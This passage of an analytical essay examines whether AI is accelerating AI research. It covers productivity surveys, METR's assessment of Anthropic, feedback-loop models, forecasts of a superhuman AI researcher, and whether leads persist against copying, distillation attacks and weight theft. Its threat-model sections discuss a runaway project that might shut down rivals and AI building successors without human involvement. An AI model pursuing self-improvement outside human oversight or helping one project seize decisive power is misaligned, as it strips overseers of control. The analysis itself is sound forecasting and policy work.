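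In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, one of its models, than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, although the developers thought they had worked faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but researchers still have few reliable comparisons of the same work with and without AI.

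OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for "internal coding inference" had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is hard to interpret without the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. The figure also measures how much compute OpenAI uses to run AI researchers rather than what they discover, though a company would be unlikely to expand their use so quickly if it got nothing from them.

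### Whether models choose good research

More output helps only if someone directs it at worthwhile questions. To test this judgement, Anthropic looked for moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the 129 comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

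Anthropic picked moments when the researcher could have done better, so these results don't show that the models have better judgement than researchers. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, but each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points because there were only 129 cases.

Models did less well at judging whole research proposals. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals that AI safety researchers had compared. The best model agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and the 77 percent that Anthropic estimates for another human researcher.

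TasteVal scores actual results instead of preferences, and Opus 5.5 used experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts on the test. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, so a company could afford many more attempts by the model.

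The models still made mistakes that good researchers avoid. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. TasteVal also gives every participant a problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to find one worth solving.

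In Anthropic's most ambitious demonstration, a team of Claude agents studied how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the performance gap between a strong model trained with weak supervision and one trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

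### Work that people have already optimised

Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

AI agents made little progress in July 2026 when METR tested whether they could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People had already spent almost two years cutting its training time from about 45 minutes to under two. By April 2026, four recent improvements in the public record were credited to AI agents, according to METR (2026). When METR let agents continue from a record set in March, the best of them improved on it by only about 1.5 percent.

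METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which a human would achieve more improvement than an agent for the same money. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each over five days. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300. The apparent gains of two older models were noise. By comparison, METR values all the human work on NanoGPT at about $250,000.

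The project's maintainer reviewed the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and would have accepted about 70 percent of them. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they were less useful for other models.

These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. METR's estimate of $2,500 for a 1 percent gain comes mainly from interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses about how long each change took. If people could make the same gain for $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120. If they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. METR also gave the agents constant access to 32 chips, which they probably used wastefully, though it doubts that a cheaper set-up would have produced much larger gains. It didn't test people and agents working together, which is how AI companies do much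 of their research.

Cunningham and Shetty explain the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. Agents pick the low apples, the easy improvements, faster than people can, but they can't reach the high ones however long they try. A program that nobody has optimised still has many easy improvements left, so a 52-fold gain there is compatible with a 1.5 percent gain on NanoGPT. If this is right, spending more on the same agents soon stops helping, and the next large gain requires a better model.

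Newer models may already be more capable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models in November that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### METR's estimate of the overall speed-up

None of these figures directly shows whether a company's models are improving faster than before. The most thorough attempt to find out is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR staff, equivalent to two and a half people working full-time, spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

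METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. METR thought that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of it.

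The estimate relies mostly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

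Outsiders can't check the most important inference, that AI caused the faster progress. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the remaining evidence mainly concerns tasks with clear answers. Lorica still considers the main finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

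In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

A company can double its pace without reaching the point where AI alone keeps progress accelerating. Anthropic was adding chips and staff throughout the period that METR studied. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether the feedback would be strong enough if those inputs stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

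return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. For the last number in the formula, they use the relation between training compute and ECI scores. Scores rise by about 4.5 points with each doubling of compute, which corresponds to a value of 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

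The middle number, x, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. Since 1 × x × 6.5 must exceed 1, x must exceed about 0.15. If software becomes twice as efficient, models gain 4.5 points, and at about 15 percent a point, research effort roughly doubles. With a return of 1, doubled effort is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate as ideas get harder to find. If each point adds less than about 15 percent, growth slows.

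Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate x from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not yet clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The product of the three numbers is then only about 0.56, so the feedback would die out without more chips and people.

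This conclusion changes easily. The threefold growth in efficiency is an estimate for pretraining alone, and Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year. Using tenfold in the formula, with everything else unchanged, raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent per point, so the estimated 9 percent is enough. The table shows this and a few other illustrative changes.

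| Assumptions | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold and research effort fivefold a year | 11% | 9% |
| Staff make up only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |

The tenfold case is only an illustration, because the other inputs would probably change too. Research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, given how quickly OpenAI has expanded its use of coding agents. The value of 6.5 may also be too high. A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, combined with the usual growth in training compute, would imply about 25 ECI points a year, but Claude gained only 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026. If each gain in efficiency adds fewer points than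 Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold rises again.

The fourth row applies the fourfold gain only to the staff's share of research effort, because experiments still need chips. The 9 percent figure also combines data on two models, since the employees were describing Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

The last row matters most for what happens next. Its 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the latest points to have added more than the earlier ones. Results from TasteVal support this. Since December 2025, each ECI point has come with a gain of about 16 percent in how efficiently models use experiments, compared with less than 5 percent before. If experiments make up two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, that gain alone would add about 10 percent per point. This assumes that models choose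 most of a company's experiments and do as well on large ones as on TasteVal's small tasks. The feedback may therefore be close to sustaining itself, or already doing so, but these data aren't enough to tell which.

### What forecasters expect

METR's assessment had its largest effect on the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the doubled pace and METR's guess of 80 percent to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. This takes more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. If about half of AI progress comes from more computing power, AI has to make software progress 2.4 times as fast to speed up overall progress that much.

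A speed-up of 1.7 times would put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. This surprised the forecasters, because even their most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. In August, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

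They reached these dates with several methods. Extending the recent rise in research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI has automated points to late 2027. Among the runs of their detailed model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 times in November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

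The methods agree more closely than independent ones would, because most of them use data from Anthropic and METR's estimate was the biggest single influence on the forecast. With METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, the same calculation would have given a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The forecast's model is also very sensitive to single inputs. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's results into an earlier version, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

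The group's record so far is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of its members, found that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75 percent. AI had still advanced faster than many people expected.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's results much as the AI Futures Project does, and adds that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

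Experts surveyed by METR in 2025, before most of these measurements, were more cautious. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. People with outstanding forecasting records gave it an 8 percent chance.

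## Whether faster progress widens a lead or rivals copy it away

The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but that leaves open how many companies will have one. If several build one within weeks of each other, faster research may not change their ranking much. If one company does so months before the others and keeps its advances to itself, the same speed-up could extend its lead until rivals can't catch up.

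### What a head start is worth when nothing leaks

Suppose two projects improve by the same rule and learn nothing from each other. Each project's capability A grows at the rate A^p, the kind of rule Ord starts from. In the Jones equation, p is 1 + λ − β, so it is above 1 exactly when r, the returns to software research, is above 1. The leader starts at a capability of 4 and its rival at 1. The table, which is only an illustration, shows the rival's capability when the leader reaches 100.

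| Exponent p | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage | Rival's delay, in units of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 81 | 1.2-fold | 2.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 4-fold | 1.4 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 15.5 | 6.5-fold | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 2.8 | 36-fold | 1.0 |

If p is 0.5, the square root of each project's capability rises by the same amount in the same time. While the leader's capability grows from 4 to 100, the rival's grows from 1 to 81, so the leader's advantage shrinks from fourfold to about 1.2-fold. If p is 1, both grow by the same percentage and the advantage stays fourfold. If p is 1.5, the leader grows by a larger percentage than the rival and reaches 100 before the rival reaches 3.

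The row for p = 1.1 is closest to Forethought's estimates. Davidson and Houlden's central figure for r was 1.2, which gives a p of 1.1 if λ is 0.6. In that row, the leader's capability rises 25-fold while its advantage grows only from 4-fold to 6.5-fold. When returns are that close to the threshold, an ordinary difference in chips or staff could matter more than the head start.

In every row, the rival passes each level a fixed time after the leader, but the amount the leader gains during that time varies from row to row. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would likewise widen the gap between real companies when one's system is a few months behind the leader's, making it more likely that the winner takes everything.

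A fixed delay also means the advantage eventually runs out. If no system could get beyond 100, the rival in the last row would reach 100 one unit of time after the leader, ending the lead. The leader would have only that long to turn its 36-fold advantage into something permanent, for example by shutting its rivals down, as in Yudkowsky's scenario.

### When rivals can copy

Companies learn from each other. If the leader's own research makes its AI nine times as efficient each year and the rival's own research makes its AI three times as efficient, the leader's advantage would triple every year without copying. But if the rival also copies enough to close a fixed share of the remaining gap in each period, measured on a logarithmic scale, the lead grows more slowly. In this example, copying alone would cut a fourfold gap to twofold in about four months, and to 1.4-fold in another four.

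A wider gap leaves more to copy, so the gap settles where copying cancels out the leader's faster research:

ln(gap) = (g₁ − g₂) / c

Here g₁ and g₂ are the growth rates from each company's own research, and c is the copying rate. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of 9 and 3, so they differ by 1.1 a year. The copying rate is 2 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 2 gives 0.55 as the natural logarithm of the gap, so the leader's AI is about 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. The leader, improving ninefold a year, gains that much in three months, so the rival is three months behind.

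Then AI speeds up both companies' own research tenfold. The outcome depends almost entirely on what happens to copying.

| Speed of copying | Leader's advantage | Rival's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 243-fold | 3 months |
| 5 times as fast | 3-fold | 18 days |
| 10 times as fast | 1.7-fold | 9 days |

If copying doesn't speed up, the old gap of 1.73 is raised to the tenth power, which gives 243. The rival is still three months behind, but far more progress now happens in three months. These numbers are invented too, since nobody has measured a copying rate for AI companies. The last column is the useful part because it shows that delays should shrink as progress accelerates if copying keeps up with research. If rivals stay the same number of months behind, the lead is growing.

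AI might well speed up copying. A rival with AI systems that are good at research can have them study the leader's products and papers. Reproducing an advance should be easier than discovering it, because the rival starts with clues and already knows that the result is possible. But some advances spread because people change jobs or talk to friends at other companies, and AI does little to speed that up. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, fewer people will know the details and be able to pass them on.

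How fast a rival can copy also depends on the quality of its own AI. A rival whose AI is almost as good as the leader's can copy almost as fast as the leader invents, but one whose AI has fallen 243-fold behind probably can't, and the gap widens further. A lead that is small when research speeds up is therefore much easier for rivals to erase by copying than a large one.

### Using the leader's own AI to catch up

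A rival may not need to copy the leader's methods if it can use the leader's AI. Suppose the leader's sixth model helps build its seventh, and the seventh helps build the eighth. If the leader sells access to the eighth, a rival can use it to help build its own equivalent of the ninth without paying to develop the earlier ones, and might even finish before the leader does. On this argument, recursive self-improvement makes leads harder to keep, because the leader is selling rivals an AI that can help with AI research.

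The leader could respond by using its best models only for its own research and selling a weaker or narrower version. Or it might sell access to its best models but limit how much each customer can use them. A limit would be enough if research takes a great deal of computing power, because a rival that wants to run a million copies of an AI researcher could rent only a thousand.

Holding a model back is expensive, as Hanson said of isolated projects in general, because the company loses the income that pays for its next chips. It also achieves little if a competitor sells something just as good a month later. A company with a large lead has more to gain from secrecy and less competition to worry about. The fast-follower argument therefore weakens as a lead grows, and large leads matter most for a runaway.

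Leading companies use their models for some time before rivals can buy access to them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. Companies spend part of this time on safety testing, but Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview by March, when the company surveyed them about it, and Fable was not released until June.

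### How design affects what rivals can copy

Advances are easiest to copy when they fit the rival's own system. Most developers train Transformers and write them with the same few free software libraries, such as PyTorch, so a rival can often test a published method by changing a small part of its own code.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such copying can make up for a shortage of chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with less computing power can learn the leaders' methods by hiring their staff, picking up gossip, or piecing together public clues. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Developers also put effort into an approach when they hear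 that it works, as they did with reasoning models after o1.

Epoch AI doubts this is enough to close a tenfold gap. Ideas and people also move towards the leaders, which read their rivals' papers, study their open models and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. If both sides gain equally from each other's ideas, the company with ten times the chips keeps its advantage. A follower that learns a new pretraining method today also still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps making progress.

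Distillation is more useful to followers. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The developer doesn't need the leader's code or weights, and the two models can have completely different internal designs because both read and write ordinary text. Distillation therefore gets around much of the barrier that Yudkowsky expected incompatible designs to create for transferring knowledge between AIs.

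How much of a model's ability transfers to a student depends on the skill and the student's size. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion of its weights for each word it processes. The table compares R1 with smaller models trained on its answers. It lists their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Model | Weights used per word | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
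|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium student kept nearly all of R1's skill at mathematics but lost almost a third of its score in science. A developer that wants one narrow ability can therefore copy it with little computing power, but copying a broad range of abilities takes a model closer to the original's size. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a company needs severalfold across a wide range of tasks, which is enough to narrow a tenfold gap but not to close it. Reasoning well in many settings also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower has to do for itself.

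American companies say distillation is happening on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way, when about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a similar accusation by OpenAI against Moonshot.

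A joint advisory in September 2026 from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further. It names six Chinese companies and says distillation is the core of their strategy and has made development significantly faster and cheaper. The accusers are competitors and a rival government, so they have reasons to stress copying over the Chinese companies' own research. Still, the accusations show that banning a use in the terms of service doesn't reliably prevent it.

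A leader can make distillation harder. OpenAI doesn't show customers its models' full reasoning, partly so that competitors can't train on it. Withholding the best models would work better, but it has the drawback already described. Distillation also helps a follower catch up much more than it helps them overtake, since it passes on what the stronger model can already do.

A more direct method would be to merge two models by averaging their weights, but this usually fails. Suppose one network's first unit responds to cats and its second to dogs, while in another network it is the other way round. Both networks work well, but their average has two units that each respond weakly to both animals. Networks trained separately from random weights differ like this in billions of places.

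Averaging two models' weights can work if both started as copies of the same trained network, because their units still match. Developers who adapt the same open-weight model, which anyone can download, can therefore pool some of what their versions have learned. A company that trained its own network from scratch can't easily merge its model with theirs this way. Yudkowsky was right that transferring thoughts directly between AIs would be hard, even when they share a basic design. He gave less weight to the possibility of training one AI on another's written answers.

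Stealing the model's weights would avoid all these difficulties. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on an ordinary hard drive. A thief gets everything the model has learned and can use the model for research immediately, without a training run. But the thief still needs chips to run many copies, and can't tell from the weights how the leader trained them. Unless the thief can steal again or build a successor, the leader pulls ahead again when its next model is ready.

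### How far behind rivals were in 2025 and 2026

The leading AI companies are close rivals. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, in scores published by Epoch AI in late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 points, and the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157. The uncertainty range for each score was more than ten points wide, so the order is doubtful.

First place also changed hands. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on another index on October 28, when only selected users had access to it, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Three weeks later, the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) ranked Google's latest model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 was still ahead on December 3, according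 to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). None of the three companies has turned first place into a lasting public lead.

Open-weight models show how long an ability takes to spread beyond these companies. Raschka looks for the date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar measurements, some for particular skills.

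| Open-weight models measured | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |
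| Best American model, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | December 3, 2026 | 177 days |

The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Cunningham and colleagues use a relation of 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, which makes the gap equivalent to about 3.4 times the compute. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be 16 points, or about 12 times the compute.

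A single release can change these figures a great deal. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grew to 93 days a month later only because no better open-weight model had appeared. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. These releases show no steady trend.

Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models, but Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index since 2023 was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have stayed that close through distillation and gaps in American export controls, and that a shortage of computing power holds them back. Anthropic wants tighter controls, but Epoch AI also considers computing power the biggest factor in who can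 compete.

Cloutier and colleagues describe a lead that grows and shrinks in cycles. A leading company jumps ahead with an advance that opens a new era, such as reasoning models or agents. Others then work out what it did and close the gap. Open models needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model. In the era of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time halves with each era.

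But the leaders also sped up. In the era of agents, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, compared with 120 days between leading releases in the previous era. Open models were therefore about two releases behind when they matched o1-preview, and about three or more behind when they matched the first agent models. This doesn't prove that the gap in ability has grown, since each release may now bring a smaller improvement, but a shorter delay doesn't necessarily mean that the lead is shrinking.

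These measurements give little evidence that copying is speeding up as fast as research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress has been about twice as fast since October 2025. If copying had kept pace, lags should have halved since then. Epoch AI's general measure instead rose from three months to four, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider. Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro fits better with copying keeping pace, but his figure for Amazon Ergo a month later was 175 days. Two releases and one year are too little evidence to show whether copying is keeping up.

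### What public rankings leave out

Public rankings cover only released models, but a company's unreleased models matter most for recursive self-improvement. Suppose a leader finishes training a model 114 days before releasing it, and a follower matches it 93 days after the release. The follower is then 207 days behind, minus however long it waited to release its own model. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached his scores earlier in private.

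Well-known tests also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models are less reliable than Claude in long sessions and very far behind on a few unfamiliar tests, although they do unexpectedly well on many others.

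Cloutier and colleagues ran into the same problem. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the tests they had chosen, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They think this is partly because of the software Anthropic has built around Fable, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure.

Companies with equal scores can also have different prospects. One may have reached its score through its own research and the other by distilling the first company's model. If the first company stops selling access to its model, the second can't continue at its old pace. Rankings also don't measure how many chips a company has. A company with ten times the computing power of a rival can run ten times as many AI researchers, and Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap in capability within a few years even if the gap in chips stays the same.

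The most useful evidence would be a ranking of how much each company's best internal model speeds up its own research, but no such ranking exists. METR's eleven-week assessment came closest, but it covered only Anthropic. The same assessment of OpenAI and Google might have shown whether all three companies were accelerating together or one was beginning to pull away. The public scores from autumn 2026 are compatible with both.

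### Yudkowsky's two scenarios in December 2026

In 2013, Yudkowsky described one scenario in which a single AI project pulls far ahead of its rivals and another in which many projects advance together. The scenarios differ on six conditions, which can now be compared with the facts.

| Condition | Situation in December 2026 | Scenario it fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange between AIs | Methods transfer easily between similar designs, and distillation transfers many skills | Many rise together |
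| Secrecy | Leaders hide their training methods but sell access to most of their models | Between the two |
| Number of projects | Three companies take turns in front, with several others months behind | Between the two |
| Source of the decisive gain | No company has revealed an advance that rivals couldn't soon match | Many rise together |
| Growth onto more hardware | A single model can use very large numbers of chips | One project runs away |
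| End of the curve | No late spike has turned a small lead into a gulf | Many rise together |

Some of these judgements are less clear than they look in a table. Exchange between AIs has become easier because designs converged, as Hanson predicted, but companies guard their weights, and much of the distillation takes place against the wishes of the company that made the model.

The leading companies borrow a lot from published research and from each other, but they also improve through their own staff, chips and internal models, so they don't fit either scenario well. They also publish much less than Google did in 2017. In the scenario where many rise together, no single part of the economy could "go FOOM by itself". But METR's results suggest that one company's internal feedback is already having a noticeable effect, though that effect is still mixed with growth in the company's staff and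 chips.

The hardware evidence favours the single-runaway scenario. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra as one model on more than 100,000 chips, and a company can run many thousands of identical copies of such a model. Nothing so far suggests that copies with the same weights and instructions must develop separate goals, as the parts of large AIs do in the other scenario. Coordinating very large teams of copies may still prove difficult.

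For many projects to remain in competition, those that fall behind must also be able to catch up cheaply, and the leaders must not eliminate or absorb them. Followers have caught up cheaply so far, with help from distillation. No company has yet had a large enough advantage to eliminate or absorb its rivals, so whether a leader would do so is untested.

The present looks more like Yudkowsky's scenario in which many projects rise together, though with far fewer at the front than he imagined. This is weaker evidence against a runaway than it seems, because he expected the decisive spike to come late, so a close race beforehand fits both of his scenarios. He also argued that high enough returns would override the other conditions. That could happen even with today's lags, since at ten times the current pace, a 93-day lag would equal about two and a half years of progress at today's rate, roughly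 the time between GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5.2.

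## Whether the feedback runs inside one company or through the wider economy

A company can improve its software using chips it already has. Better chips come from other companies, and customers and investors supply most of the money to buy them. How far one project can pull ahead therefore depends partly on how much it can improve before it needs something from outside the company.

### Three loops with different owners

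Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can speed up its own progress. The software loop could drive a software intelligence explosion. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which makes them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of building and running chip factories, including mining the raw materials, so the world gets more chips as well as better ones.

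Forethought expects AI to take over the work in that order. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff's work to train on. Chip researchers mostly work at other companies, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, and need physical experiments to test their ideas. Automating factories requires advanced robots, which have improved slowly. The earlier loops keep running when a later one starts, so each row of the table includes the rows above it.

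| Loops running | Main delay in the newest loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | About 50% | 12 tenfold gains |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to refit factories and print new chips | About 75% | 18 tenfold gains |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 90% | 23 tenfold gains |

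The chances are rough guesses that leave out regulation and war. The gains are in effective compute. The chances are higher further down the table because research has brought higher returns in hardware than in software. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so output grows at least in proportion to input unless raw materials run short.

The fastest feedback loop, in which AI improves software alone, also involves the fewest companies. It would favour whoever started with the most chips and the best algorithms, and Forethought thinks a single company could end up with the power. If progress also needed better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have influence too, because they could withhold what they make. If it needed many more factories, power would spread to mining, construction and energy companies, and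 countries that build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would matter much more.

The loops could also run one after another. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and chips become the main source of progress only later. The leader would have to wait for new chips, which its suppliers could also sell to its rivals. In a faster scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip making. The leader might then be far enough ahead to control the later loops too.

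### Loops that are too weak alone

Several feedback loops together might be self-sustaining even if none is on its own. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if these effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

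A simplified example with two sectors shows how this works. Let S be the quality of AI software and H the quality of chips, both starting at 1, and suppose they improve at the rates

dS/dt = S^0.6 × H^0.5

dH/dt = S^0.5 × H^0.6

If chips stay as they are, software (S) improves at a rate proportional to S^0.6. Because the exponent is below 1, each doubling of software cuts its percentage growth rate by 24 percent. Chip progress slows in the same way if software stands still. When both improve together, software and chips (H) remain equal and each grows at the rate S^1.1, so every doubling raises their percentage growth rate by 7 percent. With time in years, a thousandfold improvement in software takes 37 years on the old chips and 5 years if the chips improve too.

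Each sector falls short of the threshold of 1 by 0.4, and each link between them has a strength of 0.5. Growth accelerates if the product of the links is greater than the product of the shortfalls, as it is here (0.25 versus 0.16). If either link were cut, for example because an AI company lost access to new chips, the product of the links would be zero and growth would slow down again.

Whether this kind of acceleration widens a lead can depend on who is able to buy the chips. Suppose the leader's software and the newest chips both start at 4, a rival's software starts at 1, and only the leader's AI helps to design chips. If the chip makers sell to both companies, the rival's software reaches 73 by the time the leader's reaches 100. The lead shrinks from fourfold to 1.4-fold even though progress speeds up throughout, because the feedback inside each company is too weak to sustain acceleration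 by itself. If the leader could keep all the new chips, the rival's software would reach only about 15, and its chips would be 25 times worse than the leader's.

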